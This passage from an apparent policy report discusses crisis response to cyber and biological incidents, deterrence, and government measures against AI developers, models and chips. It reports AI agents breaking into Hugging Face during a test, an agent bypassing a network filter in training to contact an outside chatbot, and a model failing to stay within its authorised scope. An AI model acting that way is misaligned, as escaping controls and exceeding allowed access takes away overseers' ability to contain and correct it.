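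Retaliation against a government can usually wait. The United States took eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya and was still able to impose sanctions. But saying nothing in the meantime can look like indifference, so ministers should at least say that the investigation continues and that they have not ruled out a response. They should avoid promising a severe one, because they may later find that no state was responsible.

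### Signs that a limited response looks like preparation for war

A government may intend a cyber operation as a limited response that ends the exchange, while the target sees it as the start of a war. Intrusions are especially easy to misinterpret because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage, and Lohn observes that even the intruder may not have decided which. Investigators might one day learn more by questioning a captured AI agent, but its operator could give it new instructions at any time.

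The target's leaders will judge the operation partly by what they find on their own networks. Code in a propaganda company's server suggests a limited purpose. The same code in a railway, a port or an air-defence system suggests that someone wants to stop troops from moving, and an intrusion near nuclear command systems would be more alarming still. The responding government can watch for several signs of this interpretation:

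- The other side raises its military alert, disperses aircraft or sends ships to sea without a scheduled exercise.
- It moves military communications to backup systems or disconnects networks that the operation did not touch.
- Its hackers turn from ministries and companies to ports, railways and fuel supplies that an army would need.
- Its officials stop calling the operation a cyber incident and start calling it aggression, or ask urgently about a system that nobody meant to target.
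- It brings diplomats' families home, recalls reservists or cancels military leave.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A careful administrator would disconnect neighbouring networks after any intrusion, and leaders may use angry language for a domestic audience. Physical preparations for war are more informative because they are expensive and take time. Analysts should compare them with what the country normally does at that time of year, and check whether they began before or after the operation. Several independent signs within a day or two of the operation deserve more attention than one dramatic statement.

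The responding government should also look for causes of the escalation in its own conduct. Another department may have moved warships or announced new export controls in the same week, and the target may mistake these unrelated decisions for a coordinated campaign. The cyber operation may also have done more than its planners reported. If a rival disperses its aircraft hours after an operation that was supposed to disable one propaganda server, the government should find out what else ran on that server before approving a second operation.

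## Responding to a biological incident: outbreak control, investigation and retaliation

Officials have to start controlling an outbreak before they know whether it is natural, because the disease keeps spreading while they argue about who caused it. Their control measures can destroy evidence or offend a country whose help they need. After a cyberattack, by contrast, a government can disconnect the damaged machines and take months to decide whether to retaliate.

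### What health and security agencies need from the same outbreak

Public health agencies want to share samples, case records and genetic sequences widely, so that doctors can recognise the disease and laboratories can develop tests and vaccines. Police and intelligence agencies want to restrict the same material, because a published detail may warn a suspect, and a court may reject a sample if nobody can show who handled it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that this conflict can slow both the investigation and the medical response.

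Patients also treat the two kinds of agency differently. A man may tell a nurse where he has been and whom he met, but refuse to tell a police officer. If he expects the nurse to pass on his answers, he may not seek treatment at all. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where participants discussed this problem. They agreed that health and security agencies had to coordinate, but thought merging their work would probably do harm, partly because people lose trust in health services that treat disease as a security matter.

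Agencies can settle much of this before an outbreak. Laboratories could divide the earliest samples, seal one part as evidence and use the rest for research. Health officials could publish the symptoms and the genetic sequence while the police keep suspects' names and purchases secret. The United States has a protocol under which health, security and defence officials meet as soon as an unusual biological event appears, look for signs of an accident or an attack, and resolve disputes over evidence. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that no single federal authority oversees such protocols and that recent staff cuts have removed many of the people who knew how to run them.

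Coordination between countries is weaker still. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise about a deliberate outbreak in an invented country, Vestia. The exercise exposed major gaps in how health and security leaders shared information. The paper also reports that the experts involved could not agree on whether the United Nations needed a permanent coordinator for such events.

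### Detection: when to bring in the security agencies

Participants in RAND's ten Viral Uplift exercises ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need, according to Shenk and colleagues. Surveillance means watching hospital visits, laboratory results and waste water for signs of disease. It helps investigators as well as doctors. Without a record of what is normal, investigators may be unable to tell an unusual outbreak from an ordinary disease in a place where nobody had looked for it before.

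In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered the money restored to 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues. More money would not solve every problem. Participants at Livermore complained that officials often did not know what to do with surveillance data or who was supposed to act on it. They also noted that the methods for finding a disease's origin differ from those for deciding how to protect people.

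Once doctors report something unusual, the health ministry must choose between calling in the security agencies at once and waiting for stronger signs of an attack. If it waits, patients recover or die, hospitals discard samples, and witnesses forget where they were. If it calls them in immediately, they may classify data that doctors need. The ministry can reduce this risk by inviting security officials to its first meeting but letting them withhold information only for a stated reason and a limited time. The security agencies have too much control if laboratories are waiting for permission to publish a sequence, and too little if detectives first hear of a strange cluster of cases from a newspaper.

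### Containment: what waiting for attribution costs

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the fictional scenario, in which an extremist group engineers a virus with the help of AI tools and releases it. The 14 participants, who included specialists from the United States, China and Germany, discussed the crisis at three points in the story, which the designers called moves.

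At the first move, 13 countries had reported 54,712 cases and 821 deaths. Investigators suspected a deliberate release but had not identified a culprit. By the second move, 28 days later, they had identified the group responsible, but cases had grown 6.6-fold to 363,333 and deaths 11.8-fold to 9,715. If the growth rate was constant, cases doubled about every ten days.

Deaths rose faster than cases, doubling about every eight days. They went from 1.5 percent of cases at the first move to 2.7 percent at the second and 7 percent a year later. One likely reason is that people die some time after doctors count them as cases, so many who would die were still alive at the first move. Hospitals in the story also ran short of ventilators. Ministers who judge an outbreak by its first weeks could therefore badly underestimate how deadly it is.

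To see how waiting for attribution would worsen an outbreak, suppose that isolating patients, tracing their contacts and limiting travel would lengthen its doubling time from about ten days to about twenty. This effect is invented, but the starting point and growth rate come from the exercise. One government acts at the first move, and the other waits 28 days until investigators have identified the attacker.

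| Days after the first move | Cases if control starts at once | Cases if control starts on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| 14 | 88,000 | 141,000 |
| 28 | 141,000 | 363,000 |
| 56 | 363,000 | 936,000 |

By day 28, waiting has caused about 222,000 additional infections. By day 56, the difference is about 573,000. It keeps growing even though both governments use the same measures after day 28, because the slower one had more infected people when it started them. Twenty-eight days is quick for an attribution. The FBI took more than five years to trace the anthrax letters of 2001 to a single flask.

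The calculation does not predict how a real epidemic would go, because growth would have to slow down. An epidemic that kept doubling every ten days would infect everyone on Earth within six months. In the exercise, the average doubling time over the following year was about 33 days, and the scenario ended with more than 856 million cases and 60 million deaths, figures the designers chose with the help of an epidemiological model. The participants mostly discussed how to prevent the misuse of AI tools, so the exercise offers little evidence about which control measures real leaders would choose.

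The Center for Health Security's *Lessons from the exercise*, written for a different training exercise on a pandemic, also concludes that a government may have only a brief period to contain an outbreak at its source, and that leaders have to act on incomplete data to do so in time.

Part of the search for a culprit is nevertheless urgent. If someone released a pathogen deliberately, they may have more of it, and in the NTI scenario investigators found that the group had drafted plans for other attacks. Experts in the 2019 exercise disagreed about how much attention and money to spend on finding the perpetrators in order to deter future attacks. The disagreement is easier to settle if officials separate the search for remaining material, which protects people during the outbreak, from decisions about punishment, which can wait.

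Measures against other countries need the most care. Governments can justify travel limits by where the disease is spreading, but they should apply the same rule to allies and rivals. Even limits imposed without suspicion of wrongdoing can discourage cooperation. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, dozens of countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for detecting the variant. A country that expects this treatment has a reason to delay reporting its next discovery. If case reports from abroad become slower or less detailed after a border closure, the closure may be doing more harm than good.

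An outbreak during a military crisis would be even harder to handle. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a war game in which a biological incident emerged while an adversary was attacking American airports, and players had to manage civilian and military medical demands at once. Natural outbreaks also happen during wars, and troops moving between crowded bases can spread them, but leaders already under attack would be strongly inclined to treat an outbreak as part of the attack.

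### Investigation: what international bodies can do

Scientists can sometimes tell which laboratory engineered an organism, because laboratories assemble DNA in characteristic ways. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system examined engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use routinely, and identified the right laboratory for 81.9 percent of them. That success rate does not apply to a real attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that such systems recognise only laboratories whose work appears in their training data, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely absent. Filling the gap would take ten to a hundred times as much data. Even a correct match would identify only the laboratory and would not show who was responsible for the attack.

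Other governments may also refuse to believe one country's scientists, particularly if the findings rest on secret intelligence. An international investigation is more credible, but no existing body has both the right to enter a country and the authority to say who is responsible.

The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It set up no inspectorate, and negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly established in 1987, is a separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) can investigate outbreaks whatever their cause.

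| Procedure | What it allows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article V | Any member can ask others to consult about a problem, if necessary at a formal meeting | Power to compel answers or enter a laboratory |
| BWC, Article VI | Any member can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate | A way round the veto of a permanent member |
| BWC, Article VII | Members help a country if the Security Council decides that a breach has endangered it | Permanent teams and supplies |
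| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any UN member can request an investigation; experts visit the site, interview witnesses and take samples | A permanent inspectorate; a right of entry; a standing mandate to name the culprit |
| WHO health regulations | WHO can request information and offer to send experts | A right of entry; authority to judge whether a state broke the BWC |

The Secretary-General's Mechanism has led to three investigations, all of alleged chemical attacks, so nobody knows how well it would work for an alleged biological attack. It also suits events that look deliberate from the start. Neither the Mechanism nor WHO is well suited to an outbreak of unclear origin, since WHO can study the disease but is poorly placed to investigate a crime, and the Mechanism offers little until somebody alleges one.

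Russia showed in 2022 that a government can also use these procedures to spread an accusation. It claimed that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. It called a formal meeting under Article V, which ended without agreement, then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed, but the vote could not settle the matter for people who already believed the claim. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the BWC remains important but cannot deal with suspicions about its most powerful members.

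In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. Many at Livermore welcomed this as a break with the US government's long opposition to formal verification. Others doubted it could succeed, because it had no public plan and would go through a forum where rivals can block it. AI might find suspicious patterns in purchases or publications, but inspectors would still need permission to enter a building.

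A government that suspects an attack will usually want to start its own investigation immediately. It can still make the results easier for others to accept by sending sealed samples to laboratories in several countries, including at least one that is not an ally. In NTI's 2025 exercise, an international commission of inquiry did not form until a year after the authorities had identified the attackers. In a real incident, the first patients' samples might no longer exist by then.

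### Accountability and retaliation

Before choosing a punishment, ministers have to decide what they are holding another government responsible for. It may have ordered a release, run an unsafe laboratory, tolerated a terrorist group or hidden an outbreak. Proof that it hid an outbreak would not prove that it had done any of the other things. The Soviet Union lied about the outbreak at Sverdlovsk, for example, but the release there was an accident.

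The 2019 exercise ended with this kind of decision. NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* describes how German experts found that the strain was genetically engineered, investigators linked it to terrorist groups in Vestia's neighbour Carta, and the Security Council called an emergency meeting. These events don't show that Carta's government knew about the groups. Vestia would do better to ask Carta to make arrests and give investigators access, and judge it by its response, than to punish it because the terrorists live there.

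If the evidence shows that a state ordered an attack, the victim has much the same choices as after a cyberattack, up to armed force where the law permits it. The BWC rules out answering with a biological weapon. Bombing a suspected weapons laboratory could release pathogens inside it, a risk that few other targets carry. The strike would also destroy evidence and, if the suspicion was wrong, might kill scientists who were studying the disease.

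Retaliation does not stop people from infecting one another, so the victim can usually postpone it until the outbreak is under control, unless investigators have good evidence that the attacker is about to release more of the pathogen. In that case, officials should look for the narrowest action that would secure the remaining supply.

### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 shows how an outbreak can damage relations between countries that never agreed on its cause. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the disease to Wuhan, where doctors first identified it. President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus".

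On 19 April 2020 the Australian foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origin and early handling of the pandemic. A few days later the prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. Although Australia had not accused China of releasing a virus, the comparison with weapons inspectors implied that China might be hiding something serious, and Chinese officials treated the proposal as a political attack. Later that month, the Chinese ambassador said that consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef.

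In May, China suspended imports from four Australian meat processors and imposed duties of 80.5 percent on Australian barley. Later in the year it obstructed imports of coal, lobster, timber and other goods, and imposed duties of more than 100 percent on wine. China justified these measures on technical grounds, such as labelling errors and unfairly low prices, and it had begun its barley investigation in 2018. In November 2020 its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included the call for an inquiry and Australia's decision to ban the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. The call for an inquiry probably led China to impose the measures sooner and on more goods, but it was not their only cause.

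The dispute fits the definition of horizontal escalation because it spread from public health to trade. The escalation may also have been inadvertent, if Australian ministers did not expect a request for an inquiry to provoke such a broad response. Australia did not apologize or back down, and its exporters found other buyers for much of what they had sold to China. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024.

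China accepted a similar request when it came from a larger group. On 19 May 2020 the members of WHO adopted a resolution, drafted by the European Union and supported by more than 130 countries, that called for an impartial evaluation of the international response to COVID-19 and for work on the virus's origin. The resolution placed the evaluation under WHO and did not single out China. These terms made it weaker, since it gave investigators no new right to enter Chinese laboratories.

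An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, but China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase of research, which included laboratory audits. WHO then set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, after what Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe as largely unsuccessful attempts to obtain early data and samples from China. In June 2025 the group said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, with the virus passing to people from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information it had requested from China.

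In 2021 American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, but they disagreed over whether it had a natural origin or came from a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA moved to the laboratory explanation, with low confidence. Robert Kadlec, who presented the Pentagon's work on deterring biological attacks in March 2026, has argued that the pandemic began with a laboratory escape and that governments should treat it as a matter of state accountability, according to an annotated bibliography by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Livermore. The unresolved question of the virus's origin can therefore still influence how a defence ministry interprets the next outbreak.

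The dispute lasted because evidence was missing. China's refusal to share data is consistent with a laboratory accident, but also with embarrassment over the wildlife trade or a habit of secrecy. Other governments could have complained firmly about the withheld data without taking a position on the origin. That complaint would have been worth making whatever the origin, because countries need early data in any outbreak. Participants at Livermore warned that in a biological crisis allegations may spread faster than evidence and influence policy before anyone has established the facts.

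### When defence looks like preparation for attack

A government that has suffered a biological incident will probably expand its defences, as the United States did after 2001. It may build secure laboratories, study how a pathogen could become more dangerous, and vaccinate soldiers. Each of these could also support a weapons programme. Researchers need dangerous samples to test a vaccine, and an army immune to a disease could fight in an epidemic that disabled its opponent.

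The BWC does not resolve this ambiguity, because whether it permits work depends largely on the work's purpose. It allows biological agents in types and quantities justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A foreign intelligence service may be able to photograph a laboratory or count its purchases, but it cannot observe the purpose of the work directly. Participants at Livermore noted that defensive research is often hard to distinguish from work on weapons. They also discussed a 2020 Chinese defence paper that denied any interest in offensive weapons. China has said nothing publicly on the subject since, which could mean that its policy is unchanged or that it has something to hide.

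The United States has also run secret biodefence projects that other states could have taken for weapons work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. Neither project used a real weapons agent. American officials considered the work defensive and legal, but they had not disclosed it in the annual reports that BWC members exchange, and some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the treaty. Washington would almost certainly have called the same projects a weapons programme if Iran had run them in secret.

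Suspicion can also help sustain a real weapons programme. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their work. That belief made the Soviet programme easier for its scientists to justify, though it does not excuse the Soviet Union, which expanded the programme after signing the BWC.

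RAND's Viral Uplift exercises explored how an incident might start such a race. After the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. An accident can have this effect because it shows everyone that a weapon of that kind is possible. The designers wrote the race into the scenario, so the exercises cannot show how likely one is. Their main finding is that participants' assessments and recommendations depended on the judgements they made about four issues:

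- whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally;
- whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular hostile groups and states;
- where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie;
- how to trade security against scientific and commercial progress.

The answer to the first question affects the others. An official who thinks AI mainly strengthens existing threats can watch known weapons programmes and terrorist groups. One who thinks AI has fundamentally changed the threat may doubt that any list of suspects is complete, and will be more willing to accept broad restrictions. She may also be quicker to see a rival's new laboratory as part of a race. Better disease surveillance is useful in either case, which may help explain why participants ranked it first.

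The race would be hard to stop once states had joined it. Participants in the NTI exercise saw no feasible way to prevent a state from using AI in a weapons programme except by influencing its intentions. Governments therefore have good reason to avoid frightening one another. They can put civilians in charge of new research, publish its aims and budget, and invite foreign scientists to visit. They can also complete their annual BWC reports, which only a little over half of members have done in recent years. Some details must remain secret because they would reveal weaknesses to an attacker. Livermore participants suggested American reports on chemical weapons as an example of how much a government can safely disclose.

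Before approving a project, officials should ask how they would interpret it if a rival were doing it. If a rival starts vaccinating its soldiers soon after their country does, or cuts off scientific exchanges, it may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Officials would then do better to explain their actions privately, and perhaps offer vaccine, than to build another secret laboratory.

### Deterrence by punishment and by resilience

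A country can try to deter an attacker by threatening to make it suffer (deterrence by punishment) or by persuading it that an attack would fail, for example because it could not obtain the materials (deterrence by denial). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both insufficient against biological attacks and propose deterrence by resilience. An attacker has less to gain if the target country detects outbreaks early, treats patients quickly and recovers soon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers also now treat public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

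Resilience could deter an attacker by reducing what it gains from an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state would gain 10 from a biological attack and lose 30 if the victim retaliated, and it believes it has a 20 percent chance of being identified and punished. The expected punishment is 6, so the attack is worth 4 to the state. To deter it by punishment alone, the victim would have to raise the chance of punishment above one third. But if better hospitals and faster vaccines cut the gain to 5, the attack would be worth minus 1, even if the chance of punishment stayed at 20 percent.

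Resilience also works without attribution, so it cannot cause retaliation against the wrong country. It reduces the harm from natural outbreaks and accidents, which no threat can deter. Threatening punishment costs less than building a national system of laboratories, but leaders may then have to retaliate on doubtful evidence or lose credibility.

Neither approach would deter every attacker. Participants at Livermore thought that most terrorist groups have little interest in biological weapons because they want visible attacks they can claim credit for. The exceptions are apocalyptic groups, such as the one in the NTI exercise, whose members expected to survive the pandemic in a well-stocked compound. In the example, a group that did not fear punishment would still gain 5 from attacking a resilient country, so resilience would save lives but not deter the attack.

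States and terrorists have used biological weapons too rarely for the historical record to show which approach works better. Participants at Livermore found no good explanation for this rarity. They suggested that the taboo might be stronger than people assume, or that attackers expect more from other weapons, and they thought deterrence seemed to work only weakly. A government may therefore be wrong to credit its threats or its hospitals for the absence of attacks.

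The choice between resilience and punishment is partly artificial, since the same laboratories can detect an outbreak, speed up a vaccine and help trace an attacker. Punishment remains necessary against a state that might otherwise attack repeatedly, and the Pentagon's current policy treats attribution as central to it. But resilience should come first in the budget, because it helps whatever caused the outbreak. Resilience can't remove suspicion altogether, because a country that could protect its whole population from a disease would have less to fear from using that disease as a weapon. Such a country would be wise to share its vaccines and surveillance data with countries that might otherwise suspect it.

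## Acting on AI developers, models and chips

When an AI system contributes to an incident, governments can act on the company that developed it, on the model, and on the chips that models need. They can do this in addition to older responses, such as repairing networks, isolating patients and punishing attackers. The newer measures may prevent a second incident, but most also affect people who had no part in the first one. A rival government may see some of them as an attempt to stop it from developing AI.

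### The measures and their limits

| Measure | Who can order it | How quickly it works | Whether it can be reversed | Effect on an open-weight model already copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | Courts, regulators, legislative committees | Hours if the developer cooperates; months if it resists | No, once secrets have leaked | The publisher cannot see how others use their copies |
| Restricting access to a model | The developer or hosting company; some regulators | Minutes to days | Yes, quickly | None on private copies |
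| Pausing training or release | The developer; a government only where the law allows | The same day | Yes, though the lost time is gone | May delay the next version |
| Emergency regulation | Governments and legislatures | Days to months | Yes, but temporary rules often last | Binds known companies, but is hard to enforce on anonymous users |
| Export controls on chips | Governments of countries that make or design chips | Sales stop at once; the effect on AI takes months or years | Yes, but buyers may have changed suppliers | None on chips the user already owns |
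| Sabotage or armed attack | A head of government, through the intelligence services or military | Months to prepare, minutes to carry out | No | Copies elsewhere survive |

Officials should usually demand records first, because the records help them decide whether they need stronger measures. Developers delete some logs on a schedule, so investigators should ask them to preserve logs before arguing about disclosure. American investigators can require an online service to keep records for 90 days while they seek a court order. Some laws also require developers to report incidents without being asked. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These powers are much weaker against a foreign company.

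Restricting access works fastest when the developer still runs the model. The developer can then close an account, refuse a type of request or withdraw the model. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered the company's own service. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight model and run it themselves.

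A published model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An order to recall it would depend on strangers in many countries deleting their copies. Software tools present the same problem, as the withdrawal of ARTEX showed. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, conclude that preventing access to what AI can reveal "seems impossible at the moment" because safeguards are brittle, open models are not far behind commercial ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release.

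Hosting companies offer a partial remedy. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access, and a host can close their accounts. An attacker would then have to find another host or use a smaller model, which would take time. Governments can also monitor where dangerous models spread, as *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, which has the same title, the exercises behind the paper suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible.

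A pause is useful only if it covers the activity that went wrong. A company can pause training, testing, internal use or release to customers. Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so delaying a release would not have prevented the break-in. Engineers also need to fix the problem during the pause, or the risk will return when it ends.

Emergency regulation can bind companies that would not pause voluntarily. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Writing new rules takes longer than using existing powers, and ministers who rush may write rules too specific to the last failure to prevent a different one. An expiry date would make them reconsider the rules once investigators know more.

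Export controls are quick to impose but slow to affect what AI systems can do. In August 2022 the US government sent the chip designer Nvidia a letter requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. The controls matter more for future models, because training requires far more chips than it used to. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that training could take millions by 2030.

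Buyers can also evade the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. Lifting the controls may not restore earlier sales to China. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It relented in July, but within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

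### What companies and governments did in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are not known to have killed anyone, so the reaction to them is evidence about serious warnings and not about disasters. The main steps were these:

- On 7 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
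- On 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards.) Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
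- By 11 September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, which covered training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.
- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).
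- On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees.
- On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
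- On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to the Australian parliamentary inquiry into the breaches there.

The companies paused without a government order, and the early pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. It shelved GPT-6.1, but by early December it had released a similar model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with limits on the help it gives with hacking. OpenAI also rated that model Critical for cyber.

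Accounts of OpenAI's September pause in training differ over its cause. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's report describes an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The difference matters to an official who wants to know whether an escape inside the company or harm to outsiders triggers a pause.

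Several of the government measures began before the public knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC's investigation predated OpenAI's disclosure. By April, New York had finalised its RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models that takes effect in January 2027. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) dates a bill to halt data centre construction to 25 March, and lists electricity costs and job losses among the concerns behind such proposals. The presidents of the United States and China had already asked for a channel for talks on AI in May, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security.

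The company pauses, Hawley's inquiry and the Australian inquiry were responses to particular incidents. Australia has since gone further and plans mandatory safety standards and criminal penalties. The White House accord is harder to classify. It followed the summer's incidents and a public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to control its pace. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

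Voluntary measures depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A government that relies on such promises after an incident should ask what conditions would cancel them.

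The more often incidents happen, the more a country loses by responding with long pauses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a persistent feature of complex economies. He argues that a country that limits the damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to incidents. A second country starts a year later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. By the end of the third year both have a net gain of 180, and the second country then moves ahead. A year's delay can be worthwhile if the country uses it to make AI safer, but otherwise the country just loses a year of gains.

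### Acquiring or disrupting a rival's model

Pauses and domestic rules do not help much when the dangerous model belongs to a rival state. RAND explored this problem in Cyber Surprise, an exercise it ran six times and reported on in March 2026. Participants faced a Chinese advantage in using AI for cyber operations and favoured acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model. The scenario belongs to the same series as Robot Insurgency, which RAND researcher Girven presented as a way to practise for crises that have not yet happened.

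If the United States obtained a copy of the model, its defenders could use it to find and repair the same flaws in American networks, but China would keep its advantage in attack at least until the repairs were complete. Disrupting the model could reduce the immediate danger, but only if American intelligence knew where all the working copies were. Disruption could also reveal the access that made the operation possible, which China would then close.

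Both options begin with breaking into a Chinese network. Defenders who find the intrusion early may assume that it is meant to destroy the model, especially if their own forces depend on the model.

The six runs are evidence of how Americans reasoned once they had accepted that China was ahead. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree about whether it was, and Chinese officials would have a chance to respond. Beliefs about the race also seem to affect the advice people give. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another scenario that RAND ran six times, in which participants gave more aggressive advice if they expected the first country to develop advanced AI to gain a large advantage. Ministers should therefore ask whether their advisers fear another attack or fear losing the race, because repairing networks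 addresses only the fear of another attack.

Stokes also recommends preparing to copy or steal advanced AI if China develops it first. He justifies this by citing China's alleged theft of American technology, but warns that it has been decades since American intelligence was organised to collect technological secrets.

### The argument for striking AI facilities

Stokes is better known for discussing a more extreme option. His report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. It recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might try to prevent China from building AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage where he discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, followed by bombs and missiles, which he calls the option that would "carry the most escalation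 risk". At an online event in September, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. He was asking the government to prepare for a decision, although the headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China now.

A related theory holds that the threat of such attacks promotes stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect each great power not to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument rests on governments' fear for their survival, which would drive them to attack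 data centres and power supplies.

Both proposals concern AI that a rival might build in future. After an incident, a minister could make a simpler case for attacking the data centre behind it, but that case would rest on four premises.

The first is that investigators can attribute the threat. They would have to link the attack to a model, the model to a data centre, and the model's use to the rival government. They would also have to show that more attacks were likely. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail. A preventive strike is even harder to justify, because no attack has happened yet. Stokes himself warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable, so a government could bomb a data centre without knowing whether it had acted years too early or too late.

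The facility must also be essential. Training a leading model requires a huge number of chips in one place, but once training ends the developer can copy the model to other sites within hours. Destroying the original site would then not remove the capability. The most important site may also be abroad. If a Chinese company trains its model in a third country, the attacker would have to bomb a state that had no part in the dispute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that choosing where to build such centres is becoming a strategic decision as well as a commercial one.

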